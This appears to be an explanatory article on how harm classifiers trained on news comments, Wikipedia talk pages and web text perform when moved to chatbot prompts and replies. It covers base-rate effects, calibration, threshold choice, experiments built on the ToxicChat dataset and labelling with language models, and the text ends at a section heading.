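# Transferring harm classifiers trained on historical or web text to chatbot conversations

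## What a harm classifier learns and what changes in a chat

A harm classifier is a program that scores or labels a text by how harmful it is. Websites have long used these classifiers to find abusive comments. Companies that run AI chatbots now also use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and researchers run them over archives of conversations to estimate how many are harmful. But many of these classifiers were trained on other kinds of text: comments under news articles, arguments between Wikipedia editors, web pages, or books and newspapers old enough to be out of copyright.

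A classifier's source domain is the kind of text it was trained on, and its target domain is the kind of text it is used on. A domain shift is any difference between the two that can make the classifier err more often. How many more errors it makes depends on what changed, and some changes are much easier to correct for than others.

### From labels to a score, and from a score to a flag

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) is an early example of the usual method. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon looked for personal attacks in 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. They asked crowdworkers whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and collected at least ten answers for each of 115,737 comments. They used these answers as gold labels, the human labels that a study treats as correct. Treating them as correct is generous,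 because the crowdworkers agreed only moderately. They scored 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels. The classifiers counted words or short sequences of characters in a comment and turned the counts into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts numerical weights to bring the scores as close as possible to the gold labels. The only input was the comment's text, so the scores did not take into account who wrote it or what the other editor had just said.

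The meaning of a score of 0.7 depends on how the ten answers were combined into one training label. If the label is the majority's verdict, 0.7 is the estimated probability that most raters would call the comment an attack. If the label is the share of raters who saw an attack, 0.7 is a prediction that seven raters in ten would see one. Training on shares worked slightly better, even for predicting the majority's verdict.

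A moderator needs a decision, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low.

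Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, where precision and recall were both 0.63 and the false-positive rate was 0.0034. At that threshold, misses and false alarms are equal in number, so the share of comments flagged equals the share that are attacks. This makes the threshold sensible for counting attacks but less obviously sensible for blocking them, since more than a third of the flagged comments were not attacks according to the majority of raters.

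A classifier can also be evaluated without a threshold, using the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A classifier learns any pattern that predicts its training labels, even one that has little to do with harm. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, using 77,000 simple made-up sentences and an early model behind the Perspective API, a public scoring service for comments. They compared harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" with toxic sentences from the rest of the set. The AUC was 0.43, so the harmless sentence scored higher than the toxic one more often than not. The word had appeared too often in abusive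 training comments, and the model had in effect learned that it was abusive. A later version, trained with extra data to correct the imbalance, reached 0.91.

That failure occurred on short English sentences of a kind any commenter might write. A chat is a good deal further from home.

### Where the training texts come from

Two of the most widely used source datasets come from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for online discussion. The first, which researchers usually call "the Jigsaw data", contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. About 5,000 crowdworkers rated these comments for toxicity and four subtypes. The second contains about two million comments from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017.

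Civil Comments defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Borkan and colleagues describe 1,804,875 comments, of which 8.00% were toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) points out that the raters judged each comment without seeing the comment it replied to. So the label covers bad manners and their likely effect on other people in a discussion, but not dangerous text that is polite.

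Developers of language models use classifiers called corpus filters to find harmful documents in the text used to train their models, which includes web pages and digitised books and newspapers. Little of this text resembles a request typed to an assistant. A single document can run to thousands of words, while a comment may have a few dozen. Old newspapers also contain scanning errors, and their ordinary reports could include words now regarded as slurs.

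### A comment, a user turn and an assistant turn

Suppose someone comments under a local news story, "People who move here from the city are lazy, and they ruin every village they touch." The hostility is explicit, and the commenter means it.

Suppose someone types to a chatbot: "Could you please write a few lines for the village newsletter that make people from the city feel unwelcome? Thank you!" This is a user turn, meaning one message from the person. Every word is civil, and if anything is objectionable, it is what the person asks for. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast between social media users, who typically post their views directly, and chatbot users, who ask questions or give instructions. *Opir* (2026), a more recent paper on safety classifiers, adds role-play to these differences and is one of several works that treat chat as a style of its own.

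Politeness may even lower the harm score a classifier gives a request. The letters "thank" were an important feature of the Wikipedia attack classifier, presumably because people who thank each other are seldom attacking each other. That inference is reasonable on a talk page but poor when a user is thanking a chatbot for writing something nasty.

In an assistant turn, which is one message by the chatbot, the chatbot may supply the unfriendly lines in smooth newsletter prose, or it may answer, "I'd rather not make newcomers feel unwelcome, but I can help with a piece about rising rents." Compliance and refusal share much of their vocabulary, so a classifier that relies on topic words could easily confuse them.

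Developers of guard models (classifiers, usually fine-tuned language models, that judge prompts and replies) therefore treat classifying user turns and classifying assistant turns as separate tasks. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a model that takes written guidelines and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's as part of its input. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of a label Y as P(Y | X) for a prompt X and as P(Y | X, R) for a reply R to that prompt, because the reply's label depends on both texts.

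A harm classifier for chat has to take into account the conversation around a message. Suppose a user asks whether it is fine to stop taking prescribed heart tablets after a good week, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, that should be fine." No list of rude words will catch this answer, and without the question it isn't clear what the answer is about. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) points out that a message can be innocuous alone and extremely offensive given what came before. Standard training data offered little help with this. Xu, Ju and colleagues noted in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) that the Wikipedia comments developers used to train chatbot filters were single messages with no dialogue around them.

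### Three kinds of domain shift

Statisticians have names for these three kinds of difference. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) sets out the standard definitions. Here, X stands for a text and Y for its label.

In covariate shift, the mix of texts, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label for a given text, P(Y | X), stays the same. This shift can still make a classifier less accurate, because a real classifier has learned P(Y | X) only roughly, and mostly for texts like those it trained on. A classifier that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would be unaffected.

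The base rate, π, is the share of texts in a collection that are harmful. It can change even if harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. Heiser and colleagues call this prior probability shift. Others call it label shift, which is confusing because the meaning of the label doesn't change.

In concept shift, by contrast, the relation between text and label changes, as when the label comes to mean something else. The newsletter request may well breach a chatbot operator's policy against harassment, but it contains no insult and gives no unsafe advice. It is probably not hate speech either, since city people are not a protected group under most definitions. The answer about heart tablets is unsafe advice, but not an insult, hate speech or harassment. A classifier trained to find insults can identify them perfectly and still be wrong about both texts by the operator's standards.

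The share of comments a model flags can depend heavily on which kind of harm it is asked about. Yue and Vance asked the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 separately about toxicity and hate speech in the same 22,309 Reddit comments. It flagged 47.6% as toxic and 14.8% as hate speech. On 33,776 comments from the social network Gab, it flagged 63.6% as toxic and 41.0% as hate speech. The model and the comments were the same for both questions, so the question alone accounts for the gap. An insult can be toxic without being hateful, so the gap is not simply an error.

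### The base-rate calculation

Changes in the base rate deserve separate treatment, because their effect is large, easy to calculate and easy to overlook. Let r be recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of all texts, a share πr is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless and flagged. Hence

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Take a classifier with r = 0.80 and f = 0.05, and run it on 10,000 texts at three base rates.

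| Base rate | Harmful texts | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3,900 | 3,120 | 305 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 7.1% | 710 | 568 | about 465 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from nine in ten at a base rate of 39% to one in seven at a base rate of 1%.

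The two higher rates come from real dialogue datasets. The 39% is from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, for which Xu and colleagues told crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies, so it is not a natural rate. The 7.1% is from ToxicChat, a sample of opening prompts to a public chatbot demo. The 1% is a round number close to the rate in the random sample of Wikipedia comments, where 0.9% were attacks.

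For that Wikipedia study, π = 0.009, r = 0.63 and f = 0.0034, and the formula gives a precision of 0.63, as reported. But random comments contained too few attacks to learn from, so Wulczyn and colleagues added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, which raised the base rate of the labelled set to 11.7%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision on a set like that would be 0.96. Enriched test sets are common because random samples contain so few positives, but their precision and F1 are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic.

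All of this assumes that r and f stay the same when π changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that they do if the distribution of texts within each class, harmful and harmless, is unchanged. That is a strong assumption when a classifier moves from comments to chats.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies: among texts with a score of 0.8, 80% turn out to be harmful. The common yardstick is expected calibration error. Sort N predictions into bins by confidence, where confidence is the probability the classifier gives to its own answer. In each bin B take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

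ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|.

A model that classifies harm well can still be poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, and several models gave most of their answers with 90 to 100% confidence. WildGuard, the best model on prompts, had an error of 4.4% on one benchmark and 33.8% on another, so calibration measured on one kind of text is weak evidence of calibration on another.

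Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, still had high calibration error and a high rate of wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. The lowest average error in that comparison was 8.75%.

### What a new threshold can repair

If only the base rate has changed, the repair is cheap. It does not even require new labels. The share of target texts that the classifier flags, call it q, must equal πr + (1 − π)f. Solving for the base rate gives

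π = (q − f) / (r − f),

which is the two-class case of the method of Lipton and colleagues. If the classifier in the table flags 10.3% of some new collection, the estimated base rate is (0.103 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 7.1%.

The next step is to correct the scores. Heiser and colleagues give the rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem and multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a calibrated classifier moves from a source with a base rate of 39% to a target with 7.1%, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.32. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.50 on the new scale corresponds to about 0.89 on the old one.

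A higher threshold can recover the lost precision by lowering the false-positive rate, but it lowers recall too. To regain a precision of 0.91 at a base rate of 1% while keeping recall at 0.80, the classifier in the table would need a false-positive rate of about 8 in 10,000 instead of 500, and few classifiers can lower it that far without losing recall.

When chats look different from the training text, changing the threshold is at best a partial fix. A lower threshold helps if polite requests all score low but harmful ones still score higher than harmless ones. If the scores no longer follow that order, no threshold will work. Lin and colleagues found an intermediate case in a trial set of 720 chatbot prompts, where higher scores from existing moderation services went with more toxicity, but no threshold separated toxic from non-toxic prompts well.

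False-positive rates can also change. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which covers detectors for prompts that try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may yield a very different false-positive rate on real traffic. This would also distort the base-rate estimate. Suppose the true rate is 1% and recall is still 0.80, but harmless chats differ enough from the training texts that f has risen from 0.05 to 0.09. The classifier now flags 9.7% of texts, and the formula returns a base rate of 6.3%, about six times the true rate, with nothing in the unlabelled data to reveal the error.

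Matching the overall flag rate to a human one does not remove bias either. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku rate news comments from 0 to 100 and set the threshold so that it flagged only as many as the crowd had called toxic. Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, it still flagged those with four or more second-person words such as "you" about five times as often as those with none.

When the label's meaning changes, the classifier needs target texts labeled under the new definition. No threshold can turn an insult score into a score for unsafe medical advice, because the classifier never learned to tell safe advice from unsafe advice. Heiser and colleagues say that concept shift in general is hard to adapt to, since the relation between text and label has changed in an unknown way.

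Calibration alone may need only a few labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled target examples recovered most of the lost calibration. Examples of rare harms are harder to collect, because at a base rate of 1%, a random draw of 50 texts contains no harmful text about 60% of the time. Anyone who wants such examples must then look where harm is likely, as the Wikipedia researchers did with blocked users, and the labelled set again has the wrong base rate. That shift, at least, can be corrected with arithmetic, as long as some of the labels come from a random sample.

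## Experiments that train on comments and test on chatbot prompts

The most direct way to measure domain shift is to train a classifier on comments, run it on real chatbot prompts that people have labelled, and count the errors. Until 2023, such labelled prompts weren't available. Researchers who wanted harmful conversations with chatbots mostly paid people to produce them. For *Build it Break it Fix it*, crowdworkers wrote messages designed to get past a classifier, and the researchers retrained it on the ones that did. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue was collected similarly. Both datasets are useful for making a classifier more robust, but people paid to write harmful messages are a poor sample of the people who use an assistant.

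The ConvAbuse dataset, which Amanda Cercas Curry and colleagues published in 2021, came closer to chatbot prompts. It contains conversations between people and three conversational agents, labeled for abuse aimed at the agent. But those agents predate ChatGPT, and few people would have given them writing tasks such as drafting a newsletter.

### How ToxicChat was built

Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat from a random sample of the messages people typed into the public online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, dropped messages of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English messages, and masked personal details.

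Four of the researchers labelled the prompts themselves, because the prompts might contain private information that they did not want to show to crowdworkers. They took their definition of toxicity from a 2019 project on offensive language in social media. That definition was written for tweets, and they stretched it to cover requests. One of their examples of a troublesome prompt is a polite request for a ranking of races by IQ.

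On a trial batch of 720 prompts, the annotators agreed 96% of the time. Chance agreement would also be high, because two people who each called a random 7% of prompts toxic would agree 87% of the time. For the main dataset, two annotators reviewed each prompt and settled disagreements by discussion.

To reduce hand-labelling, Lin and colleagues ran the Perspective API over the first 7,599 prompts and recorded the 4,668 that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic. They labelled the rest by hand, along with another 2,756 prompts. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic. According to their blog post, 5,634 of the labels came from people.

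### Four existing tools

Lin and colleagues used half of the prompts as a test set. They first tried four existing tools on it: the Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API, and two open models, HateBERT and ToxDectRoberta. HateBERT is a language model with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, and ToxDectRoberta was trained on tweets. For the two commercial services, the researchers used the provider's own flag or recommended threshold (0.7 for Perspective).

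| Tool | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 |

The test set has about 360 toxic prompts, and the percentages in Perspective's row are consistent with ten correct flags and one false alarm. Most of what OpenAI's tool and ToxDectRoberta flagged was also toxic, but they missed 88% and 78% of the toxic prompts, respectively.

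Classifiers can also have high precision and almost no recall outside chat. In a general test of toxic-content detection, *Watch Your Language* (2023) found that Perspective's severe-toxicity score had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.02 at high thresholds. Perspective's poor recall on ToxicChat is therefore weak evidence on its own that chatbot prompts are hard to classify.

HateBERT's result is stranger because its precision of 6.3% is below the base rate of 7.1%. Flagging every prompt would have worked slightly better, with an F1 of 13.3%, and reversing each of HateBERT's verdicts would have roughly doubled its precision. A mistake in the set-up could explain this as easily as the differences between Reddit and chat, so the result should not carry much weight.

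The figures in the same row don't match the paper's description of the test. Lin and colleagues write that they scored the tools on the human-labelled part of the test set, where about 13% of prompts are toxic. With a recall of 77.3%, HateBERT would have correctly flagged 10% of those prompts, so its precision could not be below 10%, however many other prompts it flagged. The reported precision is lower than that. HateBERT's figures fit the whole test set instead, with about 87% of all prompts flagged. This matters because the whole test set includes the prompts that Perspective had labelled.

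### One model, eight training sets

Comparing finished tools can't isolate the effect of training data, because the tools differ in too many other ways. Lin and colleagues therefore trained one language model, RoBERTa-base, separately on each of six older datasets, on all six together, and on the other half of ToxicChat. They cut the older datasets to a manageable size and repeated every training run with five random seeds.

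Two of the six were social media posts and comments: tweets labelled for hate speech, and Jigsaw's comments. A third was film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, apparently as a control. ToxiGen consists of statements that the language model GPT-3 wrote. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) contributed sentences from web pages, with Perspective's verdicts as labels. The sixth was ConvAbuse. (Lin and colleagues describe ConvAbuse as the agents' own toxic output, which does not match a dataset about abuse of chatbots.)

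| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 2.5 |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.3 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 1.8 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 1.4 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 8.0 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 0.9 |
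| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 1.2 |

The most direct evidence on reusing comment classifiers comes from comparing training on Jigsaw comments with training on ToxicChat prompts. With the same model and the same test, training on Jigsaw gave an F1 of 28.4% and training on ToxicChat gave 72.1%. Most of the difference is in recall. More than half of the prompts the Jigsaw model flagged were toxic, but it found fewer than one in five of the toxic prompts.

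ConvAbuse did best of the older datasets, with an F1 four points higher than web sentences. But its F1 varied so much between runs that this lead could be luck, so the result doesn't quite show that conversations with a machine are always better training data than comments.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of text. The model stayed the same, but the datasets differed in their definitions of harm and their base rates as well as in their kind of text. Only about 7% of the Twitter set was hateful, for instance, and a model trained to detect hate speech isn't trained to flag a request for erotica. About a quarter of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat are attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules, and most of the models trained on older datasets detected an even smaller share of these than of toxic prompts in general.

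A classifier trained on all six datasets together did worse than one trained on either ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difference in domain and do not examine the combination separately, but the labels probably conflict. Each dataset has its own rule for what counts as harmful, and a classifier trained on all six learns a compromise that doesn't match any of those rules or ToxicChat's. The film reviews also add training examples that don't help with prompts. Training on more comments makes a classifier more confident about comments but doesn't teach it that a polite instruction can be harmful.

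### Adding the chatbot's reply

Lin and colleagues expected the chatbot's reply to help identify improper prompts, because an apology at the start of a reply suggests that the prompt was improper, and a reply full of abuse suggests it even more strongly. RoBERTa trained on replies alone got an F1 of 63.3%. It got 72.1% with prompts alone and 72.6% with prompts and replies together. The 0.5-point difference between those two scores is well within the variation between runs.

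The reply evidently contains a good deal of information about the prompt, but nearly all of it is already in the prompt, because Vicuna wrote its replies from the prompt alone. The label applies to the prompt, so a harmful reply to an innocent question would not count as a positive example. The result does not justify ignoring either the prompt or the reply when judging the reply.

Older tools have similar trouble with chatbot replies. *ShieldLM* (2024) tested several of them on four sets of replies, without the preceding dialogue because the tools do not handle dialogue well. Perspective's F1 for unsafe replies ranged from 14% to 35%, and that of a RoBERTa hate-speech model from 7% to 10%. The hate-speech model flagged very little and was still wrong about half the time, so these sets must contain a much higher share of harmful replies than ordinary traffic. The F1 scores therefore overstate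 how well the tools would do on ordinary traffic.

### What the sample leaves out

The pre-filter is the most worrying part of ToxicChat's design. Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether tools like Perspective miss toxic prompts, yet they used Perspective's scores to label 45% of the final dataset non-toxic. Such a tool might score a harmful request near zero if it contains no rude words. When they checked the filter on a trial batch, it would have hidden only 1 of 48 toxic prompts. But they chose the cut-off on that same batch, and 48 is a small sample. A filter that missed one toxic prompt in ten would still do this well about 4% of the time.

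Any toxic prompt that the filter hid counts as non-toxic, so Perspective is scored as correct for passing it, while a better classifier is scored as wrong for flagging it. The pre-filter therefore inflates Perspective's score, and ToxicChat probably understates how many polite but harmful requests comment classifiers miss.

The other limits are more ordinary. The prompts come from one demo, over two weeks, in one language, and the people who tried a research chatbot in April 2023 were presumably curious and technical. Lin and colleagues say that traffic from ChatGPT or Bard would be more representative, but they had no access to it. Because the prompts are first messages, they also leave out any harm that develops later in a conversation.

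The 72.1% score also benefits from test data that resembles the training data. The same four people labelled both halves, using the same rules and filter, so a model could score well partly by learning their habits. A random split can also put near-copies of one prompt on both sides. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) guarded against this when splitting a different set of chatbot prompts. They grouped similar prompts and kept each group on one side of the split.

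### Bad ranking or a misplaced threshold

An F1 of 5% can result from poor ranking, which no threshold can fix, or from a badly placed threshold. Lin and colleagues had seen in their trial that the scores were informative, but they kept the recommended thresholds to avoid tuning the tools to their own dataset. This was a fair test of the tools as shipped, but a less fair test of whether what the tools had learned transfers to chatbot prompts.

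Answering that requires a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and the usual one here is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC averages the precision at each level of recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give the base rate, which is 0.07 for ToxicChat.

The older tools look far better on this measure. *Llama Guard* reports an AUPRC on ToxicChat of 0.532 for Perspective, 0.588 for OpenAI's tool and 0.626 for its own guard model, none of which had trained on ToxicChat. The Llama Guard figure appears reliable but may be a little low, since *AEGIS* (2024) got a slightly higher one when it repeated the measurement, and Hu and colleagues got 0.70. The pre-filter inflates Perspective's figure slightly, by around 0.01 if it hid 2% of the toxic prompts and around 0.04 if it hid 10%.

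Perspective ranks prompts about as well as OpenAI's tool, and both do much better than chance. Its F1 was only 5.3% because its threshold of 0.7 was far too high for this kind of text.

The RealToxicityPrompts result supports the same conclusion. *RealToxicityPrompts* labels a text toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5, so a RoBERTa model trained on those labels in effect learns to imitate Perspective. Yet that model scored 47.7% on ToxicChat and flagged about 13% of prompts, while Perspective scored 5.3% and flagged about 0.2%. The lower cut-off in the training labels explains part of the gap, and the balance of the training data explains another part. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the dataset contains 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of Perspective's score, so about half of the original sentences are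 toxic. Training on that balance leads the model to flag more texts. RoBERTa may also interpret text better than the older network behind Perspective, so the threshold need not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's tool is the clearest case because results are available for it at two thresholds. At its default setting, it had an F1 of 20.6%. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*, published by LMSYS, the group that ran the Vicuna demo, uses a threshold of 0.02 and reports an F1 of 61.4%, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 70%. A larger model trained on ToxicChat itself reached an F1 of 82.2%. Changing the threshold therefore seems to close about 41 points, or two thirds, of the 62-point gap between the tool at its default setting and the model trained on ToxicChat.

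That fraction is rough because OpenAI had updated its model by then and LMSYS was using a newer version of the dataset. LMSYS does not explain how it chose 0.02, and if it picked the value that worked best on the test set, the 61.4% is somewhat optimistic.

The remaining loss is in ranking. Hu and colleagues measured it as recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate. OpenAI's tool caught 86% of toxic prompts when allowed to flag 10% of harmless ones, but only 39% when allowed to flag 1%. Their own detector, a simple regression trained on ToxicChat, uses the probabilities a chatbot assigns to the possible first words of its reply. It caught 81% at the same 1% rate. The two detectors differ in design as well as in training data. Still, no choice of threshold raises OpenAI's tool from 39% to 81% without more false positives, and an operator that handles millions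 of harmless prompts a day can't accept a high false-positive rate.

A classifier trained on chatbot prompts may still need its threshold tuned. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained and tested a small classifier on ToxicChat. It flagged too many prompts, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 54%. When they chose the threshold using a separate set of labelled prompts, its F1 rose from about 67% to 75%.

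The paper reports no threshold-free results for the eight RoBERTa models, so it is unclear how much of the 44-point gap between Jigsaw comments and ToxicChat comes from bad ranking and how much from a badly placed threshold. The results for OpenAI's tool suggest that the threshold could account for a large part of the gap.

### When both sides are chat

If the only problem with training on comments were that they are not prompts, a classifier trained on one set of chatbot prompts should work on another. Islam and Surdeanu tested this with ToxicChat, AEGIS2.0, and WildGuardMix. AEGIS2.0 contains adversarial prompts, users' attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, and attacks written by language models. WildGuardMix combines several open safety datasets with queries from real users. People wrote or checked the labels in all three sets, but under different rules.

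They trained DeBERTa, a 304-million-parameter language model, on each set and tested it on all three. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) repeated the experiment with LR-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. The table gives F1 in per cent for the unsafe class.

| Trained on | Model | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
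|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | DeBERTa | 87.4 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| AEGIS2.0 | LR-Guard | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | DeBERTa | 81.5 | 87.1 | 59.3 |
| WildGuardMix | LR-Guard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | DeBERTa | 75.8 | 66.3 | 74.5 |
| ToxicChat | LR-Guard | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Scores are best compared within a column, where the test set and its base rate are fixed. On ToxicChat, DeBERTa lost 13 points after training on AEGIS2.0 and 15 after training on WildGuardMix. A smaller version of DeBERTa, closer in size to RoBERTa-base, lost about 19 with either training set. In the earlier experiment, training on Jigsaw comments lowered the score by 44 points. The models and versions of ToxicChat differ between the experiments, so the comparison is approximate, but training on other chat data seems to cause between a third and a half of the loss caused by training on comments.

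This remainder is best treated as an upper bound on the effect of labelling rules, because the prompts differ too. Islam and Surdeanu compared the vocabulary of each test prompt with that of every training prompt. For 79% of the ToxicChat test prompts, the closest match in AEGIS2.0 shared less than 30% of the two prompts' combined content words. The datasets also differ in how much harm they contain, so some of the loss must again come from thresholds.

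Several results suggest that the rules matter, including the effect of model size. LR-Guard is about 26 times as large as DeBERTa and starts from a far more capable language model. It lost 6 and 15 points on WildGuardMix, compared with DeBERTa's 10 and 21. On ToxicChat it lost 13 and 14 points, almost the same as DeBERTa. A more capable model can handle unfamiliar prompts better, but it can't infer how ToxicChat's four researchers decided in 2023 what counts as toxic.

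Islam and Surdeanu also trained one model on WildGuardMix data that included four kinds of harm and another on the data with those kinds removed, then tested both on the four kinds. Removing them changed F1 by about a point or not at all for disinformation, fraud and violence, but lowered it from 87% to 62% for copyright violations. Training on other crimes is apparently enough for a model to classify a request for help with fraud as unsafe, whereas a request for song lyrics has no sign of harm in it and is unsafe only if a rule prohibits it.

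Comment classifiers can do poorly on chatbot prompts about harms their labels don't cover. *Llama Guard* reports Perspective's AUPRC for each kind of harm on the paper's own test prompts. Perspective scored 0.578 on violence and hate, which its labels partly cover, and 0.054 on guns and illegal weapons, which they don't. Weapons prompts were much rarer, which by itself lowers AUPRC, but the guard model, whose training rules included weapons, scored 0.798 on the same prompts.

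The source dataset also affects how often a classifier flags harmless prompts. XSTest contains innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 34% of these after training on AEGIS2.0, 12% after ToxicChat and 6% after WildGuardMix. All three datasets are collections of chatbot prompts, so an operator who knew only that could not predict the rate of false alarms.

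Hu and colleagues came closest to a test that holds the text fixed. They labelled several thousand prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large archive of conversations that LMSYS collected through the Vicuna demo and a sister site. On ToxicChat, their detector had an AUPRC of 0.91 when trained on ToxicChat and 0.80 when trained on the archive prompts. The drop was much smaller on the archive prompts, from 0.98 when the detector was trained on them to 0.96 when it was trained on ToxicChat. AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, and both sets of prompts come from much the same users, so differences in selection and labelling are the most likely explanations.

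They think the archive prompts are easier because fewer of them are ambiguous. OpenAI's tool scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in the archive set above 0.5, compared with 14.9% in ToxicChat. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of the toxic prompts in the archive set and 39% in ToxicChat, even though both sets are samples of chat from related websites.

Using the same harm categories does not guarantee that a classifier will work well on new data. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a guard model for AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The model covers 13 categories of harm. It was 73.5% accurate on an outside collection of real companion conversations with the same 13 categories. About 70% of those conversations were safe, so labeling them all safe would have been nearly as accurate.

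Training on a different source can still reduce the number of new labels needed. *Llama Guard* compares the finished guard model with the plain language model it was built on, after further training each on growing portions of ToxicChat. The guard model had already been trained on different prompts, labelled under different rules. With 20% of the ToxicChat training prompts, it did about as well as the plain model did with all of them. That 20% is roughly a thousand labelled prompts out of five thousand, and some seventy of them are toxic.

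## Labels written by language models and how they compare with human ones

A small team can label a thousand prompts in a few days, but corpus filters need hundreds of thousands of labels, often in several languages. Few developers pay people to write that many. Most instead use an annotator model, a large language model that labels each text, and train a smaller classifier on those labels.

Language models are used to label text mainly because they are cheaper than people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments, about eight cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. At those rates, two million labels would cost roughly $166,000 from people and $2,200 from the model. Both figures would be higher for a corpus of documents, which are longer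 than TikTok comments. Using a model also spares people from reading large amounts of abuse.

Developers usually define the harms they care about, write the definitions into a prompt, and label a small set of texts by hand to check the model's answers. They then run the model over a large sample and train a small classifier on the resulting labels, because annotator models are slow. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, timed both kinds of model on the same kind of processor. The language model Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages, and Celadon, the small classifier they trained on its labels, took five. At those rates, a billion passages would take Llama 3.1 about four years and Celadon about five weeks.

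The annotator model's labels may differ from human labels, and the small classifier's labels may differ from the annotator model's. Testing the classifier on more of the annotator model's labels measures only the second kind of error. The small hand-labelled set is the only way to detect errors in the annotator model's own labels.

### Fifteen newspaper passages

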